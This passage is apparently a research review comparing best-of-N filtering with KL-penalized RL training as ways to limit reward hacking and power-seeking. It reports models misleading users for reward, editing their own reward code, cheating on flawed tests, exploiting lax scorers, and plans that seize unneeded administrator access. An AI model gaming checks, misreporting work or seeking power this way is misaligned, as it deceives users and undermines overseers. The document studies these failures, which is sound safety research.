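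A similar limit does apply to the probability of a particular outcome. With k bits of feedback, an agent can make the outcome at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the best strategy without feedback, because an agent without feedback could guess the k bits and be right with probability at least 1/2ᵏ. But this limit is relative to the best possible strategy, not the model's usual behavior. If a model could game a task on its first attempt, the best strategy without feedback already games it every time, so the limit doesn't restrict how often an agent with feedback can game it.

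Safety depends on how feedback changes the model's tendencies. A message that the last attempt failed may carry only one bit, but it becomes part of the prompt for the next attempt. The probability cap doesn't limit how much a new prompt can change the base distribution.

### Reward and reflection within one context

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) measured such a change in OpenAI models. In its main task, a model could earn a high reward only by misleading the user about the state of some work. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,240 independent attempts.

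In the version with feedback, the model saw its reward after each attempt. If the reward was too low, the model received a prompt to reflect on how to do better, then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The run ended once an attempt earned a high reward. GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of these runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. The models' weights did not change during this experiment.

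Repetition alone doesn't explain the 2%. There were no cases in 10,240 attempts, so the rate per attempt is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Ten independent attempts would therefore include a case at most 0.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had 512 runs, so 2% is about ten cases, but even allowing for sampling error, the true rate would be about 1% or more.

The paper doesn't state how many attempts each run of this task allowed. In a companion experiment on related tasks, it used 512 runs of ten attempts and 128 runs of five. The main task also had 512 runs for GPT-4o-mini and 128 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o-mini probably had ten attempts per run. The exact number matters little, because at 0.03% per attempt, reaching 2% would take about 70 independent attempts.

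The gap is larger for the other models. GPT-4o gamed the task in 0.2% of 1,024 independent attempts, and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. At o1-mini's rate, it would take more than 300 independent attempts to have a 97% chance of at least one that games the task.

This result occurred because the earlier attempts changed the distribution that the later ones came from. Strong selection did not cause it, because stopping at the first high-reward attempt selects no more strongly than best-of-N over the same number of attempts. A long scoring horizon did not cause it either, because each attempt received its own reward.

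McKee-Reid and colleagues also used both methods to collect training examples from GPT-4o-mini, with the same budget of output tokens for each. The first task rewarded agreeing with the user's philosophical views, which the model did readily. Independent attempts produced 282 to 336 examples and reflection only 71 to 91, presumably because the reflections used up tokens. On a harder task later in the series, independent attempts found too few examples to continue in two of three repetitions, and reflection in one. The models had by then trained on different examples, so the later comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method as well. Still, the results suggest that independent sampling needs fewer tokens to find common behaviour and that feedback helps most with rare behaviour.

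After training on the examples found through reflection, the model very occasionally edited the code that computed its own reward. It did so in two of three repetitions, and never after training on independent attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that the experiment was too small to support firm conclusions about commercial training.

### What else could explain the difference

Unlike in the independent attempts, the model in the runs with feedback saw reward information and its earlier attempts, and was prompted to look for a way to do better. In the main task, the researchers drew one of four similar reflection prompts at random each time. On the other tasks they used a single fixed prompt, and again found that reflection led to gaming on all but the most extreme task. The result therefore doesn't depend on randomly varying the prompt, but every version included an instruction to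 reflect.

Such an instruction could have a large effect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. Changing only the wording of the instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest instruction was to implement the function and pass all the tests, and the strictest was to stop and explain if the model found a flawed test. A prompt that draws attention to a low reward might raise GPT-4o-mini's rate from near zero to 2% even if the model never saw the results of an earlier attempt.

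Seeing earlier attempts could also affect a model's answers without any reward. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) compared independent answers with answers that a model wrote one after another in a single response, with no reward between them. In a simple path-finding task, the independent answers covered only 11 distinct paths before new ones became very rare, and the sequential answers included strategies that the independent ones had missed. Some of the effect that McKee-Reid and colleagues found may therefore come from avoiding repetition. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models shown their earlier solutions often thought less and changed little. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same code on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, despite an error message each time.

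The task also made gaming unusually likely, because no honest attempt could earn enough reward to end the run. In ordinary work, a second attempt often succeeds honestly, which ends the loop.

An experiment could separate these influences by comparing three groups with the same token budget. The first would make independent attempts with the reflection prompt from the start, the second would see its earlier attempts without their rewards, and the third would see both the attempts and their rewards. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of showing the rewards.

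### Later comparisons

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made parts of this comparison, mostly for capability. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, letting it retry once after a verifier rejected its answer. At large budgets, this matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 40% fewer responses. At very small budgets, independent attempts did slightly better.

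Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback between them, raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% on a set of realistic software tasks, averaged over their models. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. They did not compare this with the same number of independent attempts, so feedback could have produced more cheating than independent attempts or less. Ten independent attempts would include cheating 98% of the time if a model had a 33% chance of cheating on each attempt at every task, but only 33% of the time if it always cheated on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The observed 38% lies between these extremes.

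Letting the models exit the loop and flag a faulty task for a person made a larger difference. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Feedback can also mislead a model that started with a correct answer. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results and found that even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy the faulty tests.

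More rounds of feedback do not reliably correct the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build whole software systems while repeatedly running visible tests. It measured hacking as the gap between the pass rates on those tests and on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap persisted as the search went on under three search strategies, and it grew in several settings. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together, so it measures overoptimization more than deliberate cheating.

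In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected a later program that contained memorized answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. All three strategies relied on repeated refinement, so the study doesn't show whether independent attempts would have done better.

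*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct comparison. It compared three evolutionary search methods, in which a model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far, with 8,000 independent samples on each of five tasks, mainly using GPT-5-mini. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, and with equal numbers of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

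On a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary method seemed to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. But its best program scheduled only three of the transactions, and the scorer accepted it. When Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. These programs had the top score in 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task.

The size of the original lead suggests that the exploit was rare or absent among the independent samples, but Oved and colleagues don't report its rate there. Even zero cases in 8,000 samples wouldn't prove that feedback made the exploit easier to find. That result would put the rate below about 0.04% per sample, so up to 7% of sets of 200 independent samples could still contain a case. Each evolutionary run also had 200 proposals, and the exploit appeared in only 3 of the 120 runs, or 2.5%.

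Feedback clearly multiplied the exploit after the search had found it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score. When samples are independent, finding an exploit once doesn't make it more common in later samples, although one copy is enough to win a best-of-N selection. The quality of the evaluator also mattered. On the two mathematical tasks, where the scorer checked that each solution was valid, no evolutionary run ended with an exploit.

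## The base model and the method of search as rival explanations

Even if two developers select equally hard and score only single answers, one can see far more reward hacking than the other. One may filter finished drafts while the other trains the model towards higher scores, and they may also start from different models. Each difference suggests a rival explanation for the safety of best-of-N. Filtering may be a safer way to search than training, or the drafts may be safe because the model that writes them already behaves well.

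### Whether training breaks a correlation that filtering keeps

The argument about the method of search comes mainly from the comments under Buck Shlegeris's December 2022 post. The commenter davidad noted that people's ratings are systematically wrong; for example, people rate an impressive made-up answer above "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features that impress people tend to accompany real merits, such as consistency with other sources, and a model trained to predict text preserves some of this correlation. Reinforcement learning on ratings pushes the model to produce the impressive features without the merits, whereas filtering preserves the correlation because every draft still comes from the original model.

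In the programmer's case, detailed diagnoses are probably right more often than vague ones, so picking the most detailed of 16 drafts would usually help, even though it would sometimes mean choosing the one with the invented bug. Training could teach the model to write detailed diagnoses whether or not it has found a bug.

Shlegeris agreed about the ratings and the correlation in ordinary text. He doubted that training with a KL penalty breaks the correlation more than best-of-N does.

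### Training with a KL penalty as reweighting

His doubt rests on a result that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain. If p is the base distribution and π the trained model, the training maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

Now take the exponential tilt of the base distribution on the raw score, p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

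β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p\*)

Only the second term depends on the trained model, and it is largest when π equals p\*. Ideally, then, training produces this tilted version of the base distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's complete runs, so the result isn't limited to single answers.

Under this reweighting, two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities. If 80% of the base model's answers with a score of 0.93 are correct, then after ideal training 80% of the model's answers with that score will still be correct. The same is true of best-of-N. Both methods change how often each score occurs, but not how good an answer with that score is likely to be. Shlegeris concluded that nobody can tell which method does worse at a given score without further assumptions about how scores relate to true value.

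Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. Filtering samples directly from its target, while training only approximates its own. Without a penalty, training's target is a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. davidad suspected that real training would collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty could restore the others. Lawrence Chan, another commenter, replied that the developer should then use a stronger penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that training approaches the reweighted distribution as it converges, and notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early. How far real training ends up from the ideal remains in dispute.

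### Toy examples of broken correlations

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which training does worse than filtering. A model has three modules. Module A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true and C only persuasive. They produce random numbers a, b and c, which the model combines using weights that add up to one:

truth = w_A·a + w_B·b
persuasiveness = w_A·a + w_C·c

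The evaluator measures only persuasiveness. Suppose the weights start out equal, the modules' outputs average 1, 1 and 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary answer then averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. If training can change only the weights, it puts all the weight on module C, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. Best-of-36 also reaches an average persuasiveness of 2, but it raises truth to about 1.17, because the winning drafts tend to have a high value of a.

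Filtering is also inefficient in this example. If module C's output averages 4 instead of 2, training reaches a persuasiveness of 4 at once, while filtering needs about 1.5 million drafts to match it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the model in the example can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. Filtering can increase truth and persuasiveness together by generating many samples and picking the best, but the model can't increase both. He added that, with a KL penalty, the two methods can differ in this way only if the model has such a limit. Marks replied that real networks may also be unable to represent the reweighted distribution well. Both were uneasy about assuming that a model's abilities compete for influence, an assumption that Christiano said leads directly to the conclusion. Marks also pointed out that harder filtering always yields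 more truth in his example, so the example can't explain the overoptimization researchers observe in best-of-N.

Erik Jenner's example assumes only that the score and the true value are correlated normal variables. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples then also gives an unusually high true value. Training could instead shift the average score without changing the true value. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.5, with both quantities measured in standard deviations above an ordinary sample.

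| Method | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 nats |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 nats |
| Training that shifts only the score | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 nats |

The numbers partly reconcile Jenner's view with Shlegeris's. Breaking the correlation adds 1.8 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty favours keeping it. But the penalty helps only if training can find the shift with the lower divergence, and Jenner was unsure what kinds of change reinforcement learning from human feedback makes.

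In Chan's example, filtering samples by reward and training with a KL penalty give different results even when training works perfectly. The base model is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, or one adversarial sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. For training with a KL penalty to make it equally rare, β would have to be about 21,700, and the average reward of the ordinary sentences would then rise only from 50 to 50.04. With β = 1,000, the trained model would return the adversarial sentence almost every time.

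As Chan mentioned, the problem goes away if the developer clips such errors. With all rewards capped at 100 and β = 1, ideal training returns the adversarial sentence once in 10,000 samples, and the ordinary sentences average 99. Filtering has an advantage here because it ignores the size of the error, and capping the reward has the same effect.

### Comparing the methods at equal usefulness

Jenner suspects that filtering seems safer than training only because nobody filters hard enough, which is a more basic doubt about the comparison. Getting answers that raters like as much as a trained model's would probably take too much computation. Strong filtering, like training, can break the correlation between high ratings and true answers. For example, raters may prefer simple answers because they can judge them with more confidence, and the simplest answer that still looks good may tend to be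 false.

davidad expected that some of the highest-rated answers would also be among the most useful, though he accepted that others would be useless. But the existence of good answers at the top doesn't determine how often selection returns them. That depends on how common each kind is in the base distribution. Jenner came to accept that training is probably worse than filtering, but thought the difference might not matter in practice if both suffer badly.

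Chan made a similar point with numbers. Reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that are 30 nats or more away from what the base model would write. Matching that by filtering would take e³⁰ drafts, or about ten trillion, which nobody does. He added that "Best-of-exp(30) is not clearly safe either". The probability cap supports this, since at that N it gives no protection against any exploit with a base probability above one in ten trillion. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected extreme outputs to be a worse problem for filtering than for training. Training can change how a model produces its answers, while filtering can reach high scores only by sampling more and more extreme answers.

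A comparison between best-of-16 and a fully trained model therefore mixes up the method with the amount of improvement. If 16 drafts don't reach the quality a developer needs, she will raise N, switch to a stronger model or train the one she has. She can then infer little about the resulting system from the safety of best-of-16.

A fair comparison would match the methods on how useful their answers really are and then measure the hacking. Matching on KL divergence doesn't achieve this, for the reasons Gao and colleagues gave. Matching on the evaluator's score is better but still flawed, since hacks raise the score. When Gao and colleagues matched on the score, best-of-N had no lasting advantage. davidad objected that their experiment doesn't cover the gap he was worried about, between a quick human rating and what a research group would conclude with unlimited time.

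Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard programming task in 2% of drafts and hacks the tests in 0.01%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solves it 60% of the time and hacks the tests 5% of the time. The pretrained model needs about 46 drafts to have a 60% chance of including a correct solution. If the evaluator always prefers a hack, best-of-46 returns one 0.5% of the time, about a tenth of the trained model's rate. If the pretrained model instead hacks in 0.2% of drafts, best-of-46 returns a hack 8.8% of the time, and the trained model is safer. As long as hacks and correct solutions are both rare, best-of-N multiplies their rates by about the same factor, so which model is safer depends on the ratio of hacks to correct solutions in the base distribution.

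Using a stronger model to reach the required quality carries its own risk. In the original post, Shlegeris argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably safer than prompting because it gets the same performance from a less capable model. The same reasoning applies to weak filtering. In davidad's reconstruction of the argument, models can turn on their developers only above some level of ability, so a method that gets more use out of each model lets people do the necessary work before their models reach that level. davidad doubted several of the premises, but if they hold, training could be the safer method at equal usefulness.

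*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, a follow-up to the debate, discusses a method that trains the model without maximizing the score. Developers put the human rating in front of each training text, then prompt the finished model with a high rating. Asking for a rating that people regularly achieve exploits the raters less than seeking the highest possible rating, but it still exploits them somewhat, and more so as the requested rating gets more extreme. If this is right, how extreme the score is matters more than whether the model's weights changed.

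### Rewards with very large errors

The evaluator makes a single huge error on Chan's adversarial sentence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluator makes such errors at every scale. The paper models the score as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

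"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Suppose one in a billion of the base model's answers scores above 1,000. A model that returns such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by about 1 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, returning such answers once in a million times brings the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. The true value hardly changes, because nearly all the model's answers are ordinary. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

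Filtering has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only answers that score above a threshold, assuming that errors in the score are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail than it does. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the base model's average, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

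Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the limits for best-of-N when the true value lies within a fixed range.

| Error in the score | Average true value as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the base model's average |
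| Normal, but most variable for bad answers | Can fall below the base model's average |

The plateau equals the average true value that a developer would get by reweighting the base distribution by exp(true value/b), where b is the scale of the errors. Unlimited filtering with such an evaluator therefore yields only as much true value, on average, as moderate KL-penalized training on the true value itself.

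Independent errors, even heavy-tailed ones, remove the benefit of selection but don't make the answers worse on average than the base model's. The last row is more worrying. It resembles the case Yano and colleagues described, in which wrong answers are selected because their scores are more spread out. In one simulated case, best-of-N failed even though the evaluator ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

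At any fixed N, some benefit can survive heavy tails. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that capping how much more likely any action can become still allows a gain in true value where a KL penalty fails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for scores whose tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. For such scores, the average under best-of-N can grow only like a power of log N, so, unlike in KL-penalized training, it can't become arbitrarily high at a small divergence.

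They propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. At the extreme setting, it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, the quantity that the probability cap limits. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping the sign. Results were unstable with the KL penalty and smoother with higher-order Rényi penalties. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N would have picked the same answers at every power.

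This is the clearest case for filtering as a safer method of search, but it may not apply to ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger one would overrate. A model that returned the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They warn that future evaluators may have heavier tails, and that clipping the scores can do harm where extremes matter, for example by leaving a trading agent with no incentive to avoid huge losses.

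Light-tailed scores don't guarantee that filtering works, though. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Using a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, a smaller relative of the one in the earlier test, to pick the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking a single draft. The spread of the scores did not predict which combinations would fail, because it doesn't show whether the extreme scores belong to correct answers.

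### Where a safe base distribution would come from

Reweighting and filtering both take the base distribution as given. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn asks where a developer would get a trustworthy one. Nobody can write it down explicitly, so the natural candidate is a model trained on human writing and prompted to answer as a good person doing the task. A single sample is then about as safe as such a person and no more capable.

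Drawing many samples and keeping the best changes both of these at once. A model asked for biology research may imitate a gifted biologist on her best day, then one more gifted than any real person. The unlikely outputs also include text in the voice of a deceptive AI pretending to be a gifted and well-meaning human. Jermyn therefore thought quantilizing adds little to the safety of the underlying model. He expected the computation to be better used to train a larger model for longer.

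The reply to Jermyn was that the gain in safety is relative to systems with no base distribution, but that doesn't help a developer who would otherwise use the model's first draft. The same commenter thought the trade-off between power and safety mattered less than the chance that the training distribution was never safe.

He also suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to save the extra computation that filtering requires. This would make the method more like reinforcement learning, because the second model becomes a new base distribution. If a developer repeats best-of-16 and retraining five times, and each new model copies the filtered answers perfectly, an output can become about a million times as likely as it was at the start.

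### How often current models hack

Jermyn had models of human text in mind, but developers in 2026 usually draw drafts from models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning. Measured rates of hacking in such models can be high. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked less than its predecessors on tasks that have no honest solution.

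| Model and type of impossible task | Ordinary or neutral prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's models differ even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

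METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating also made the model's usefulness hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Anyone comparing methods at equal usefulness has to decide first how to count cheating, or a method could reach the required level by cheating.

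These rates come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in ordinary work are probably much lower. But ordinary work does include some impossible tasks, for instance when a test contains a mistake. Every honest draft then fails the test, so best-of-N selects a hack if any draft contains one. At a rate of 20% per draft, best-of-16 would return a hack 97% of the time if the drafts were independent, and even at 3.8% it would do so 46% of the time. If the model instead always hacks certain tasks and never hacks the others, selection adds no hacks to those the model already produces.

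The cap that best-of-N places on an output's probability is relative to the model it samples from, so it doesn't limit the effects of any reinforcement learning that model has already had. Suppose an exploit appears once in a billion drafts from a pretrained model, and reinforcement learning raises its rate to 1%. The cap for best-of-16 on the trained model is then 16%, which is 160 million times the pretrained model's rate. The short horizon of best-of-N doesn't undo what the earlier training taught either.

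For common hacks, then, the choice of base model matters more than anything in the selection step. In OpenAI's test, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra cut the hack rate from 48% to 0% without any selection. Reducing N from 16 to 1 with the older model would still have left the rate at 48%.

It takes a lot of testing to show that a base rate of violations is low enough for weak selection to help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to consider such results together with the evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested. Even if the model couldn't tell, a developer would need about 48,000 attempts without a violation to be 95% confident that best-of-16 would return one less than once in a thousand answers, whatever the evaluator prefers.

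## Whether weak selection prevents power-seeking

A short horizon does little against reward hacking in single answers, because those hacks need only one step. It may do more against power-seeking, since extra access is useful mainly later. Suppose the programmer asks for a plan to keep her company's software running, and a share r of the model's plans would make the AI an administrator on machines it doesn't need. Weak selection limits the chance that best-of-N returns such a plan to at most N·r, whatever the evaluator prefers. If a short horizon means the score gives no credit for what the access makes possible later, and these plans are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, the chance stays at r for any N.

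The weak-selection argument holds only if power-seeking plans are rare before any selection. The short-horizon argument holds only if the score excludes the later benefits of power and doesn't favour power for some other reason, as it would if requests for broader access succeeded slightly more often. A group of theorems about power-seeking bears on both conditions.

### Decision rules that favour more options

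*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that maximizes utility dies in the two where death gets the 10 and survives in the other four.

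The proof works by swapping. Take an assignment under which the agent dies. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it survive, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. Every assignment that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changes like these redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If n distinct changes do so each time, then among all the permuted versions of any utility function

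(number favouring the larger set) ≥ n × (number favouring the smaller set)

A rule favours one of two sets if it is more likely to pick an outcome from that set than from the other. Choosing the larger set counts as power-seeking because Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach it, and staying alive leaves more options open than dying does.

The result doesn't require the agent to maximize utility. An agent that minimizes utility also survives in four of the six cases. A *satisficer*, which picks at random among the outcomes above some threshold, never favours death. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in two cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for seven rules, including best-of-k (their name for best-of-N) and quantilizers, and extend it to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available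 options. So best-of-N and quantilizers don't avoid the theorem merely by optimizing less.

But the proofs for these two rules assume that all options are equally likely before selection. Turner's forum post about the paper, also titled *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, likewise lists quantilizing only "with a uniform prior over plans". This assumption matters a great deal for best-of-N.

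### Equally likely outcomes and rare ones

If best-of-2 draws from the three Pac-Man endings with equal probability, it returns the highest-ranked ending with probability 5/9, the middle one with 3/9 and the lowest with 1/9. Survival is therefore more likely than death in four of the six assignments, as the theorem requires.

On average over the six, however, Pac-Man survives two thirds of the time, the same rate as with a single random draw. An exact maximizer also averages two thirds, so in this example selection of any strength leaves the average survival rate unchanged. Survival is common because Pac-Man survives in two of the three equally likely endings.

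The result changes if survival is rare. Suppose the base distribution gives survival a total probability of one in a million, split evenly between the cherry and the apple. The table shows the probability of survival, with two assignments in each of the three middle columns.

| Base distribution and rule | Death ranked last | Death ranked second | Death ranked first | Assignments favouring survival |
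|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, best-of-2 | 89% | 67% | 44% | 4 of 6 |
| Equal, exact maximizer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4 of 6 |
| Survival rare, best-of-16 | 0.0016% | 0.0008% | about 0% | 0 of 6 |
| Survival rare, best-of-1,000,000 | 63% | 39% | about 0% | 2 of 6 |
| Survival rare, best-of-2,000,000 | 86% | 63% | about 0% | 4 of 6 |

Best-of-N can't favour survival under any assignment until N reaches about 693,000 (19.4 bits), when the chance that at least one draw survives passes one half. If death ranks second, only one of the two fruits beats it, so N has to reach about 1.39 million.

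The theorem no longer applies because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry doesn't swap their base probabilities. Weak selection therefore prevents the theorem's conclusion when power-seeking outcomes are rare in the base distribution and N is well below one over their probability. If all outcomes are equally likely, weak selection doesn't prevent that conclusion.

Which case a real model is closer to depends on how the model behaves before selection. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Random moves usually get Pac-Man killed early, but reaching an ending chosen at random from all those of a full game would usually require him to stay alive. A language model trained to finish tasks is more like a driver with a destination, so the safety of random behaviour is poor evidence that the model's plans are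 safe.

A base distribution can also look safe only because its plans rarely work. If half of the few working plans take over the company's machines, an evaluator that scores plans only on whether they work will select a takeover half the time it finds a working plan.

### Rewarding actions or final outcomes

Retargetability also helps explain what a short horizon changes. Turner and Tadepalli compare two ways of assigning rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. The player has five possible first moves, and suppose every one except climbing down the ladder leads to death.

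If the reward depends on the first move, a maximizer usually chooses one of the four moves other than the ladder. For most assignments of reward, the player dies. If the reward depends on the screen visible after 1,000 steps, most assignments make it best to survive and leave the first room, since far more screens are reachable from outside it than from inside. The ratio of these two counts gives n in the theorem, so the tendency can be very strong.

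Both agents maximize, so weak selection can't explain the difference. The paper describes retargetability over actions as less concerning, but also less useful, than retargetability over final outcomes. A developer who chooses a short horizon faces the same trade-off.

Whether the theorem gives a reason to expect power-seeking from best-of-N on single answers depends on what the evaluator scores. If it scores a plan for clarity, changing its preferences changes which text it selects, and nothing in the theorem suggests it will favour plans that gain power. An evaluator that forecasts downtime over five years is selecting among futures, and many of the futures with little downtime may be easier to reach with control of the machines.

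### What the counting leaves out

The theorem counts permuted utility functions, but developers don't choose evaluators by shuffling utilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues, and Thorstad expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions. For example, an agent that assigns a utility of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to every other outcome will shut itself down. Most permutations of those utilities would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the utilities it has, so the permutations matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

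The errors of real reward models have a structure that random shuffling lacks. Only measurement can show whether these models overrate plans that gain access, and the theorem is little help with that.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Similarly, if dying in three different corners counts as three endings in the Pac-Man example, a maximizer now dies in 60% of the permutations. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the deaths alike, but then we can no longer predict what it will do by counting outcomes.

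Thorstad's other main objection concerns how much power an agent would seek. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, agents that value keeping their options open might still not disempower humanity to keep them open. This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe. It is less relevant to milder cases, such as a model acquiring administrator rights it doesn't need, where the model may have little reason to forgo the benefit.

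In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner himself calls the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided, though he still thinks the results are informative about systems that choose by outcomes. A commenter there gives an example with three options in which the relation "most permutations favour" is circular, so it can't always rank options. Another suggests that an agent that accepts correction may need to give weight to means as well as ends. For best-of-N, that would require an evaluator that gives a low score to a plan that locks out the staff, even when it correctly predicts that the plan would reduce downtime.

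These objections weaken the case that power-seeking is the default, but the case for weak selection still depends on power-seeking being rare in the base distribution.

### How many bits a dangerous plan needs

A 2021 post by itaibn0, listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, criticizes quantilizers on different grounds. It argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to a few bits. More precisely, a quantilizer that picks from the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies does about as well at any goal as an optimizer that can use only n bits, give or take a constant, to specify its strategy.

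One half of the argument is that if the best strategy n bits can specify makes up at least about 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller fraction always picks something at least as good. The other half uses a numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one of them probably appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its number, which takes only about n bits.

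In best-of-N with 16 drafts, even an all-knowing evaluator can choose only which draft to return, and that choice carries four bits. Someone replying to itaibn0 described a robot that learns to make coffee by imitating people who steer it with a joystick. In their comparison, a robot that quantilizes over the top 25% of those people's actions is like a human imitator combined with a superintelligence that is allowed to send only two bits.

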